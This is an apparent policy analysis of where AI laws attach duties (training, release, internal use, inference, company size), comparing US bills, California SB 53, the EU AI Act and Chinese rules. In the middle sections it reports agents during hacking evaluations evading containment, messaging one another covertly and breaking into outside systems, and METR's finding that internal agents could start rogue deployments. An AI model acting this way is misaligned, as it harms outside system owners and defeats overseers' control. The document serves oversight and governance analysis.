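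Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists it with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes that the federal bill was meant to displace. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, treats the three laws as an emerging consensus and recommends that Congress build on them.

The EU and China define the event differently.

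| Rule | Who is covered | Release event | What falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Making the model available to a third party, except mainly for development or evaluation | Public transparency report, before or at release |
| California SB 53 | Same compute threshold | Same, in nearly the same words | Same, with risk assessments only from large developers |
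| New York RAISE Act (amended) and Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties presumed above 10^25 FLOP | "Placing on the market": first supply for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, paid or free | Technical documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary, plus risk management for the largest models |
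| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Providers of generative AI services, with no compute threshold | Offering the service to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and algorithm filing, if the service could influence public opinion |

Under the American rules, coverage depends on compute and only the due date depends on release, while in China both depend on release. China's 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, however much computation they use. A start-up may therefore need a security assessment before opening a chatbot based on a small model, while a company that keeps a far larger model for its own research does not. Basing coverage on release makes sense for rules that are mainly about what the public reads, but it is a poor way to find the most capable models.

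The EU AI Act's release duties begin only when a developer places its model on the EU market, which can be months after it starts serving American customers. (The two-week notice to the Commission can fall due much earlier.) Free supply also counts if it is part of a commercial activity, so a company that publishes its weights to attract customers to its paid services would struggle to argue that it hasn't placed the model on the market.

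### Why lawmakers choose release

A duty at release takes effect before most of the harm a model can do to people outside the company, because most of that harm requires outsiders to have access. A criminal can't ask a model for help with an attack before it is released, unless the criminal steals the weights or has an accomplice at the company. Harm from mistaken medical or legal advice also begins when people use the model.

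Release is also the easiest stage to observe, and a regulator can check the same day whether a report is on the company's website. A missed deadline for a training notice is much harder to detect, because the regulator has to know how much compute the company expected its run to use and when it formed that expectation.

The developer also has more to report by release. Before training, it can give an estimate of compute and a plan. By release, it has a finished model and test results, and has decided which requests the model will refuse and who may use it. OpenAI wants risk assessments to fit the way a developer deploys a model, which is only possible once the developer has settled those details. If duties start at release, a university group or start-up can also train, test and discard models without filing anything, and outside evaluators can examine a model without their access counting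 as a release.

It is less certain how much the public would learn from the report. Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer would write both the safety framework and the report, and decide what to redact. Khan (2026) reviews the proposal provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Khan considers transparency the part most ready to implement because companies already publish such documents, but would add a fixed list of contents, a regulator that receives the full version and somebody to settle disputes over redactions. The FRONTIER Act's July text supplies the first two. It lets the Under Secretary set standards for justifying redactions, but it doesn't say who decides when a developer and the regulator disagree.

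Harm can also start before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. One of the models was unreleased. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Read literally, it might not cover the breach that prompted it. One incident doesn't overturn the general pattern of harm starting at release, but it shows that a model with internet access can reach outsiders before they have access to it.

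### Access for selected users

Companies increasingly release models in steps. For example, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis benchmark index on 28 October 2026, while it was available only to selected users.

If the model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, Google deployed it and owed a report once it gave any companies access to use the model in their work. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act's definition, the number of users doesn't matter, but access given mainly to find faults doesn't count as deployment. That exception would cover Artificial Analysis, since its business is evaluation.

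Early customers usually both test a model and use it commercially. If 200 companies put a model into their products and send the developer comments every week, the developer can call this an evaluation, and a regulator can point to the invoices. The "primary purpose" test doesn't clearly settle such a case. Whether the companies pay, and whether the model's output reaches their own customers, would be better signs than what the developer calls the programme. A fixed limit, such as 100 users, would be easier to apply, but it would encourage developers to stay just below it. Even 99 users could affect a great many people if they were large banks that gave the model access to customer accounts.

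The same programme would have different legal effects elsewhere. In the EU, commercial supply to a single European company would probably place the model on the market, whereas a programme limited to Americans would not. In China, access for a short list of corporate clients might not count as a service to "the public".

Security is another reason for releasing in steps. A developer may give a powerful hacking model to the makers of browsers and operating systems first, so that they can repair flaws before attackers get it. These partners use the model on their own software, so this stage looks like deployment rather than evaluation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could keep the report confidential during this stage, as long as the government had it. That seems the right compromise, because a detailed public account of the model's abilities would show attackers which flaws to look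 for. The government would still know that the developer had given outsiders copies of the model or access to it. SB 53 achieves a similar result less neatly, through redactions.

### Open weights

A developer that runs its own model can add a safeguard or withdraw the model after release. It can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. Those people can remove the safety training and keep their copies, whatever the developer or a regulator later decides.

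The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. It lists releasing the weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a developer that has sold access to a model for six months and then publishes the weights would have to publish a new report. But the report can appear at the same moment as the download. If an outside expert finds a serious omission that afternoon, thousands of people may already have the file. Same-day publication does little harm for a hosted model, because the developer can still correct its mistake. A waiting period between the report and the release of open weights would be much more useful than any addition to the report's contents.

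Khan finds a related gap in OpenAI's proposal. The proposal would have developers report serious incidents with models they have deployed, but a developer can't observe what happens when other people run an open model on their own machines. A duty to report what it observes would therefore barely cover open models after release. The developer could still pass on incidents that others report to it, but most of the protection has to come from the assessment before publication.

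### A released model that changes

Developers keep training and adjusting models after release, often under the same name. The FRONTIER Act addresses this with its category of substantial modification, which depends on a change in how the developer deploys the model. Its examples are publishing the weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model.

All three examples concern what people can do with the model. A developer that spends months on further reinforcement learning and then replaces the old weights with better ones, at the same price and with the same features, has arguably not changed how it deploys the model. The improved version might count as a "new" model, but the bill doesn't define "new". Raising the limit on how long a model can reason fits the examples more easily, because it resembles a new feature and, as the evidence on inference showed, can change what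 the model is able to do.

Several small updates could also add up to a large change without prompting a new assessment. If a model's success rate on a hacking test rises from 20% to 40% over five updates of four points each, the developer could judge each update too small to need one. The Under Secretary's criteria for substantial modifications, due within 180 days of enactment, should compare each version with the last one that had a report, not with the version it replaced.

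The EU avoids some of this by counting a provider's later work as part of the same model. The provider's duties continue after release, including keeping its documentation up to date. This requires more of developers than reporting on each major version, and it leaves outsiders fewer fixed dates on which to check them.

### Voluntary testing before release

A report published on launch day informs people but can't prevent the launch. Several American proposals would therefore have the government test models first.

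President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 makes it voluntary for developers to give the government access to their models. Officials must develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates these models. Agencies had until 1 August to design a framework under which developers could ask whether a model qualified and give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

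Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes those 30 days as preceding release to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would select together. The order thus assumes that the government gets access first, then the partners, then everyone else. If the partners have the model for another month, the government could see it two months before the public does.

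The order selects models by a measured ability instead of training compute, which makes sense because testers need access to a model anyway. It could cover a small, specialised hacking model that every compute threshold would miss. But a model that was excellent at designing pathogens and mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify. By its own terms, the order also doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or clearance, so a developer that expects bad results can decline to take part.

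### Mandatory reviews with a deadline

OpenAI's June proposal would require testing of the most capable models once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has the staff and expertise to do it. CAISI would evaluate a model and its safeguards before public release and recommend changes, but the developer would make the final decision. The developer would also publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, whatever the reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

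Khan argues that this makes a "mandatory" evaluation closer to an advisory one, in effect a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. Khan thinks disclosure and later liability could be enough for most risks. They are weakest against catastrophes, since neither would undo an engineered epidemic. Khan sees real value in not having a single government censor between a company and its customers, but thinks that removing the only means of blocking a release does real harm to safety.

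Khan thinks the deadline makes matters worse because the rule would be weakest when the testers were busiest. The earlier Great American AI Act draft implied funding of about $100 million a year. Running tests is fairly cheap, but it is expensive to hire people whom AI companies also want and to build classified computing facilities. CAISI would also lack accepted tests for some of the dangers it was supposed to assess, including loss of control over a model. Khan would either match the funding to the workload or give the testers a limited extension when they run late.

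The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the reviewers more power. It would require developers to give the NSA access to a model before its first release or after a substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government didn't finish in time.

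This bill answers Khan's first objection, since the reviewers could hold up a release, and it already includes an extension. The NSA could still have too many reviews to finish in time. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 23 new models will pass 10^26 FLOP in 2027. If a law covered those models and each review took the full 60 days, one team could complete about six a year, so the NSA would need four teams working continuously. With two teams, 11 of the 23 models could go on sale without a finished review, before counting any substantial modifications. Developers would also gain from submitting models when the queue was longest. A law could at least pause the review period while the NSA waits for documents from the developer.

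Khan contrasts OpenAI's plan with one that Anthropic published eight days later. Anthropic's plan, modelled on American aviation regulation, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. A deployment can be reversed only while the developer controls every copy, which suggests a better default for late reviews than a single deadline for everybody. If time ran out, the developer would be allowed to offer the model on its own servers, where it could still withdraw it, but not to publish the weights until the review was complete.

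## Models used inside the company and not released

When duties apply at release, a developer can postpone them for as long as it keeps a model in-house. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and never lets a customer use it. For a year, its staff use the model to write code, run experiments and produce training data for a smaller model. The company trains the smaller model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then sells it. Under the release provisions of SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the company owes no report on either model, because it never provided the larger one to a third party and the smaller one took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

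The in-house version of a model can also be riskier than the released one. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Companies may also let internal systems read private code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, which a customer's chatbot normally couldn't do.

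### Risks that arise before release

Weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist. Kwon and Casper argue that an internal model may be more valuable than anything the company sells, but that competition discourages the company from protecting it properly because isolated networks and staff vetting cost money and slow work down. Their argument is based on incentives, and they offer no record of thefts to support it.

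The evidence on loss of control is more direct. The evaluation group METR examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and explained how they monitored the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission). The agents couldn't have made the deployment very hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

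This was a judgement about what the agents could have done. METR acknowledges that the exercise was voluntary, that any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and that it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. These limits would tend to make the report too reassuring.

Companies also use internal models to speed up AI research, where staff may check less and less of the work. In August 2026 Anthropic said it was using an unreleased model, "Model 2", heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had become less confident in its risk assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. It raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models (ones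 that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low".

Most other risks, such as fraud by customers and bad medical advice, still arise only after release. An employee could misuse an internal model, but a company has far fewer employees than customers and knows who they are.

### The testing incidents of 2026

OpenAI (2026) described the unreleased model in the July breach of Hugging Face as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's fuller account, attributes most of the activity to that model. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for a hacking evaluation and meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got around the controls, left messages for one another on an internal service, and broke into outside systems to look for answers to the test.

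In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realize how significant the May behavior was, and the evaluations resumed. A few days later, the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, and the company disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

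Two days after that disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations and began searching its own test records. It found incidents dating back to April, involving Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. By September it had searched 481 million transcripts and counted four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic attributed its incidents to a configuration error. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the error had connected it to the real internet, where it attacked outside systems.

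The table applies each kind of trigger to these incidents, including those proposed in the FRONTIER Act.

| Trigger | OpenAI's research model | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^26 FLOP | Would cover the model if it was that large; OpenAI gave no figure | Would cover any model that large |
| Release | Never | A report on each model released, but not on the incident as such |
| Periodic summary of internal-use risks | The next summary, if testing counts as use | Same |
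| Incident report under SB 53 | Only if evading the controls counts as deceiving the developer | Probably none |
| Incident report under the FRONTIER Act | Probably yes, for loss of control | Doubtful |

In the text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act omits that condition and would give a developer 72 hours to report after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

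If that period had started with OpenAI's alert on 19 July, the report would have been due on 22 July, a day after the company made the incident public. Counting from what the team saw in late May would have made it due about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The bill doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's or define "loss of control". Starting the period at the earlier date would be much more useful to a regulator, though it would also bring in many false alarms.

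Anthropic's incidents are less clearly losses of control. A model that attacks a real website because its operators told it the site was simulated has arguably stayed under their control. A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outsider's systems would cover both companies' incidents and leave less room for dispute. That duty would still begin only when the developer noticed the access. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case, so the rules would also need to require developers to keep test records and search them.

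### Why companies hold models back

Developers were using unreleased models internally before any of the current laws applied. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites a METR estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

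The gap may have widened since. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their strongest models could be released safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to continue training new ones at all. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* says the unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them, a version of Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is good evidence of mathematical ability, but it doesn't show how large the gap is in other work.

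Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, as quoted in International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic more directly addressed the weakness of a rule triggered by release, since slower releases can mean longer internal use.

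None of this shows that companies hold models back because of regulation, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned a reporting duty when explaining these decisions. Anthropic cited Mythos's hacking ability when it withheld the model in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August. Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions that it trains as part of ordinary research and doesn't intend to release.

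A company that withheld a model to avoid publishing a report would be unlikely to admit it, so companies' stated reasons don't settle whether any have done this. But the incentive to do so must be weak at present, because publishing a report costs very little compared with a few months of lost sales. The incentive would be stronger under a law like the proposed American AI Security Act, which could delay a release for 60 days and require changes to the model. A developer might then choose not to release a model that was worth more for its own research than as a product.

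### Internal-use duties in American law

California and New York have tried to close this gap with separate duties on internal use. Under California's SB 53, a large developer's published safety framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review its assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Every quarter, it must also send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions, as Kwon and Casper explain. It also requires developers to register, so that the state knows which companies should send summaries.

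The FRONTIER Act would require a summary at least every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes and the Under Secretary accepts. Even with quarterly summaries, a model could spend six weeks in-house and be announced between two of them. Mythos Preview spent at least six weeks in-house before its announcement.

The bill would provide stronger checks on developers than SB 53 or RAISE. The House of Representatives text would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside assessor, whose work must cover internal use as well as released models. The assessor could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, and would report to the government at least every six months. Under SB 53 and RAISE, the state receives only the developer's summary, without the underlying test data, and has no independent way to check it. The bill would also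 allow emergency orders against internal use.

All of these internal-use duties depend partly on revenue, which is an odd test for a company that doesn't release anything. SB 53 applies its $500 million revenue test to these duties. The FRONTIER Act adds a $50 million revenue test to its $1 billion spending test, and its outside assessments start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A laboratory that sold nothing and spent $8 billion on a model for its own research would owe no internal-use summary under either, though it would still have to report incidents. Dropping the revenue test for companies with very high spending would fix this.

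The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an earlier federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to hand over code, training data and weights on request. But it would prohibit only deployment without compliance, and it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition would not cover a model used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper also point out that officials can't request material from a company they don't know is covered.

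### The dispute over the EU's AI Act

The EU's position on models that never leave the company is disputed, and Pistillo calls it an open question. If the developer later sells a model in Europe, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers the model's whole lifecycle, including the period before release.

The argument for excluding internal models from the EU AI Act starts with Article 2. It covers AI systems that a provider places on the market or "puts into service", but covers general-purpose models only when the provider places them on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On this reading, a model stays exempt for as long as the company keeps it off the market.

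The argument for covering internal models relies on Recital 97, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the recital treats the model as placed on the market. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. A model usually needs tools and access to company files before it can do much internal work, and adding those makes it part of a system. If a company gives engineers in its Paris office a coding agent built on its own model, on this reading the Act would cover that model.

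However, the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The exemption would presumably cover a model that tidies up meeting notes, but probably not one that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot. A model that designs experiments for its successor is harder to classify, and its developer would call this work research.

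A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, because the Act elsewhere distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. On his reading, a small model that a team trains to study deception would be exempt, while a general model that improves the company's next product would not. His interpretation makes more sense of the Act as a whole, since under a broader reading the Act could cover modest internal tools and leave out the most capable models. But the part about general-purpose models depends heavily on a recital, which can help to interpret an article but can't override it, so a court could reasonably disagree.

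Regulators would also learn less about purely internal models if those models don't count as placed on the market. The EU's code of practice requires developers to report in detail on a model when they place it on the market. Without those reports, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. Even on Pistillo's reading, an American company could probably stay outside the Act by keeping both the model and its output away from its European staff.

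### Separating use from experiments

SB 53 and RAISE don't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper describe two ways to define it. A functional test would be based on whether the company relies on the model's work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. A mechanical test would set a limit on something countable, such as the total compute used to run the model. The functional test is more directly tied to the danger but depends on the company's own description. A regulator could check the mechanical one, provided the company recorded the internal compute used by each model.

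A hypothetical limit of 10^24 FLOP per quarter shows how the mechanical test might work. A model with 500 billion active parameters uses 10^12 FLOP per token. OpenAI's July evaluation had 898 tasks. At 10 million tokens per task (an invented figure), one pass through them would take about 9 × 10^21 FLOP. If 1,000 engineers each used 20 million tokens a day for 60 working days, the total would be 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit would exempt the evaluation and cover the engineers' use, which would take about 130 times as much compute.

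This result doesn't hold for reinforcement learning. Generating 5 trillion tokens of attempts takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit would cover many models that are still in training. Lawmakers could exclude training, but OpenAI's agents first got around their controls during training runs. The functional test would have covered the July evaluation because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, but it would also cover almost every serious test of hacking ability.

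The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, combines the two approaches. Pistillo notes that it treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of the substance a year. He doubts that the limit on scale would work well for AI, since some purely scientific projects are very large. Requiring controlled conditions seems more useful. A law could exempt tests in an environment that an outsider had checked for leaks, and require a report if the model left that environment.

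An incident report can be required whatever the company calls the activity, so that duty doesn't depend on the line either. The definition matters mainly for the periodic summaries, where a mistake does little harm. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would generally limit the report to the most capable or riskiest model. A laboratory with 200 experimental versions would then report on one or two of them. The laboratory would still decide what counts as "substantially" more capable, so the fixed quarterly summary remains a useful backstop.

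### Secrecy and burden

Developers have good reason to worry about describing unreleased models to a government. A leak or public-records request could reveal their research methods to competitors, and a central collection of summaries would attract foreign spies. Kwon and Casper reply that nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site and drug companies submit trial protocols before they can sell a drug, and that confidentiality rules protect the information.

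Those precedents show that it can be done, but the number of people who hold the information matters. The FRONTIER Act would limit access within the Under Secretary's office to staff who need to know. It would also let any state attorney general opt in to receive the internal-use summaries, which could put copies in dozens of offices. Outside assessors could instead read the detailed evidence on the company's premises and send the government only their conclusions. This would protect secrets better and give regulators more reliable information than the developer's own summary.

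One objection is that the burden of reporting could discourage useful experiments and slow safety testing. Kwon and Casper answer that developers already do much of this work for the models they release, so extending it to comparable internal models adds less than it seems to. That is fair for assessments and security but less convincing for safeguards, because a company can't measure a model's full hacking ability with the filters on. Requiring every product safeguard on internal models would make these tests worthless, so the rule should instead require companies to contain the model during the test. Containment can slow research too, as OpenAI said of the stricter controls it introduced after July.

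## Attaching rules to running models, to companies or to chips

Laws that attach to training or release both let a developer keep a model in-house and run it heavily. A legislature could instead attach duties to running models, to companies above a certain size, or to the chips that do the computing. Each option could in principle cover the in-house model, whatever stage the developer spends its compute on, but in practice the detailed rules tend to require choosing a stage again.

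### What a cloud provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that companies that rent out AI chips keep records on their largest customers and check what those customers tell regulators, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. These companies already record which chips a customer rents and for how long, so they can bill for them. Many also record power use, traffic between machines and how hard each chip is working, to help run the service. Customers can hardly falsify the billing data. They could disguise the other signals, but probably only by slowing down their own work. The companies can't normally see a customer's code or data, so they don't know which model is running.

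If a customer rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, the provider can work out that the customer used at most about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in standard 16-bit arithmetic, and probably nearer 10^24. The provider can't tell from that figure whether the customer trained a model or used one to answer questions.

Software can predict the type of work from the hardware signals. In one set of tests that Heim and colleagues cite, it distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. They doubt the result would hold in a commercial data centre, because the researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves on a small range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. Suppose a law covers 20 of a provider's 10,000 large workloads. At that rate, the software would find 19 of them and wrongly report 499 others.

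A company that hosts a model and sells its answers sees much more than one that only rents out chips. *Beyond Training* examined the public documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon in May 2026. All four count the tokens in every request, including reasoning tokens. They also know which account sent the request, and they can slow that account down or cut it off. Commercial products already exist for 15 of the 20 monitoring and control mechanisms in the survey. The other five include cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer and measurement of the energy each request uses.

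One author assigned the ratings, though a second rater scored seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. The ratings show only that a feature exists, not that a regulator could rely on it. For example, a regulator using the token count a company produces for its own bills would have to trust the company to count accurately.

### Reporting heavy use

Caputo (2025) considers requiring cloud providers to report customers whose spending on inference passes a threshold tied to the model's training compute. This would directly address the substitution problem, because the regulator would learn of a small model with an unusually large inference budget. But Caputo warns that the scheme would be intrusive and might fail.

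A rule on running models could fail by flagging the wrong customers. Suppose that providers must report any customer whose inference exceeds the model's training compute. A popular chatbot using the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would cross that threshold after 30 trillion tokens. An attacker might generate only 10,000 answers from a 10^24 FLOP model, using 100,000 times the normal inference for each. That would take about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 18% of the model's training compute, so the provider would not have to report the attacker. Lowering the threshold to 1% would catch the attacker, but also every business that generated 55 billion tokens, or 55 million ordinary answers, with the same model.

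Compute per task would separate the attacker from the chatbot better than total compute. A company that hosts the model could estimate it, though an attacker could split a task between accounts. A company that rents out chips couldn't measure it at all. Even with an accurate figure, the attacker would look much the same as a mathematician searching for a proof or a security team testing its own network. The provider would also need to know the model's training compute, which a customer running its own model could misstate.

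Somebody would have to read these users' requests to tell them apart. *Beyond Training* compares this to communications surveillance rather than financial reporting, and says it is unresolved whether existing privacy laws allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement. Some hosts already keep records of requests. Google logs prompts and answers for 60 days for certain powerful models on its cloud service, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whatever the model's developer does. A law could require similar logs for a short list of models and let investigators see the logs only after an incident. That would be less intrusive than continuous reporting, but it would mostly help explain attacks rather than stop them.

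When someone runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, there is no hosting company to log its use. Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards trained into a model's weights, although a hosting company's controls outside the model, such as account limits, can remain in place. *Beyond Training* rates 13 of its 20 mechanisms adequate against a low-skilled user of a hosted service, but only three against a user with a state's resources and none against a state that runs models in its own data centres.

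### Rules on uses, and who gets to write them

Legislatures can also regulate how people use a model, regardless of its compute. Texas lawmakers considered one such bill, HB 1709, until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and any business using AI, other than a small one, to assess any system that materially affected people's access to services or jobs.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that such laws can burden far more people than rules on developers do. The Texas bill defined a "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Part of this problem is drafting, which a narrower definition would fix.

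Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that if training has produced a model that deceives people, its users can neither detect the problem nor repair it, and may be its victims. A rule on use makes little sense in that case. It makes much more sense for lending or hiring, where the bank or employer decides how to apply the model and can change that decision.

In the United States, the stage a law regulates may also determine which government can pass it. Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, says that the June 2026 draft would, for three years, override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. States could still regulate use and deployment. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the draft would override California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publicly summarise their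 training data, and some provisions of the state's SB 942, on watermarking AI content.

The FRONTIER Act, which Congress hasn't passed, would divide state and federal authority differently. The House of Representatives text would stop states from placing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or disclosures about catastrophic risk. Its section on state law sets no end date. States could still regulate "the use or deployment of AI systems by deployers or users", provided they imposed no duties on developers concerning development, training, evaluation or release. This leaves release to the federal government, although the same bill calls it "deploying" a model.

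Suppose California wanted anyone running a powerful model with a very large reasoning budget to report doing so, as a precaution against catastrophe. The state could probably apply that law to a bank that had only downloaded a model. If the bank fine-tuned its copy, it might count as a developer, because the definition includes any entity that trains or owns a model for internal use. California probably couldn't apply the law to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose reports would be the most useful.

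The bill is less clear about which government is responsible for overseeing a developer's internal use of models. It bars states from asking about risk policies for development, training, evaluation and release, but doesn't mention internal use. California could therefore argue that its requirement for developers to summarise internal-use risks would survive. Developers could reply that the summaries contain test results and descriptions of a model's abilities, which the bill covers separately. A court could reasonably accept either argument, so a revised bill should specify which government is responsible.

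Abroad, the division depends more on where the data centres are. *Beyond Training* points out that many countries have little computing capacity of their own and can mainly govern how people there use models built elsewhere. A rule on use may be weak, but it is one of the few these countries can enforce.

### Rules that follow the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover large developers rather than models or uses. Their sample text applies to any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Once a company is covered, regulators can examine its security, testing and internal use together, including work on models that would fall below any compute threshold. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's science office.)

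They give several examples of dangers that rules about individual models miss. A spy might steal an algorithm instead of a set of weights, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Hundreds of small models might work together without any of them crossing a threshold. A developer might use a large, regulated model to discover a more efficient design and then train a smaller, unregulated successor. Legislators could try to write a rule for each case, but a company-wide duty would cover them all, and legislators wouldn't have to predict the next one.

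One argument for attaching rules to companies is that AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. What a manufacturer does after selling a drug seldom makes that drug more dangerous, so regulators approve each product. A bank's failure can make a safe account risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Hosted models resemble bank accounts because a developer can change the weights, the safeguards or the reasoning limit after release. The comparison works less well for downloaded weights, which the developer no longer controls.

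Company triggers are also easier to maintain. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of leading developers, about five to ten firms in the United States, to change more slowly than the techniques those firms use. They also warn against using dangerous capabilities as the trigger, because a company could then avoid regulation by not looking for them.

The proposals differ in what they measure:

| Rule | Revenue | AI development spending | Period | Requires training above 10^26 FLOP? |
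|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, large developer | Above $500 million | No test | One year | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Preceding 36 months | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Preceding 36 months | Yes |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | No test | Above $1 billion | Previous or current calendar year | No |

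Only the sample text doesn't use training compute as a criterion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's size doesn't matter until it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A firm that spent $20 billion on smaller models and heavy inference would fall outside both tiers.

Whether spending counts under the bill's definition also depends on the stage. The definition covers money "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation" and doesn't mention inference. The cost of generating attempts during reinforcement learning presumably counts as training. The cost of serving customers almost certainly doesn't count, and a company could argue either way about its engineers' everyday use of a model.

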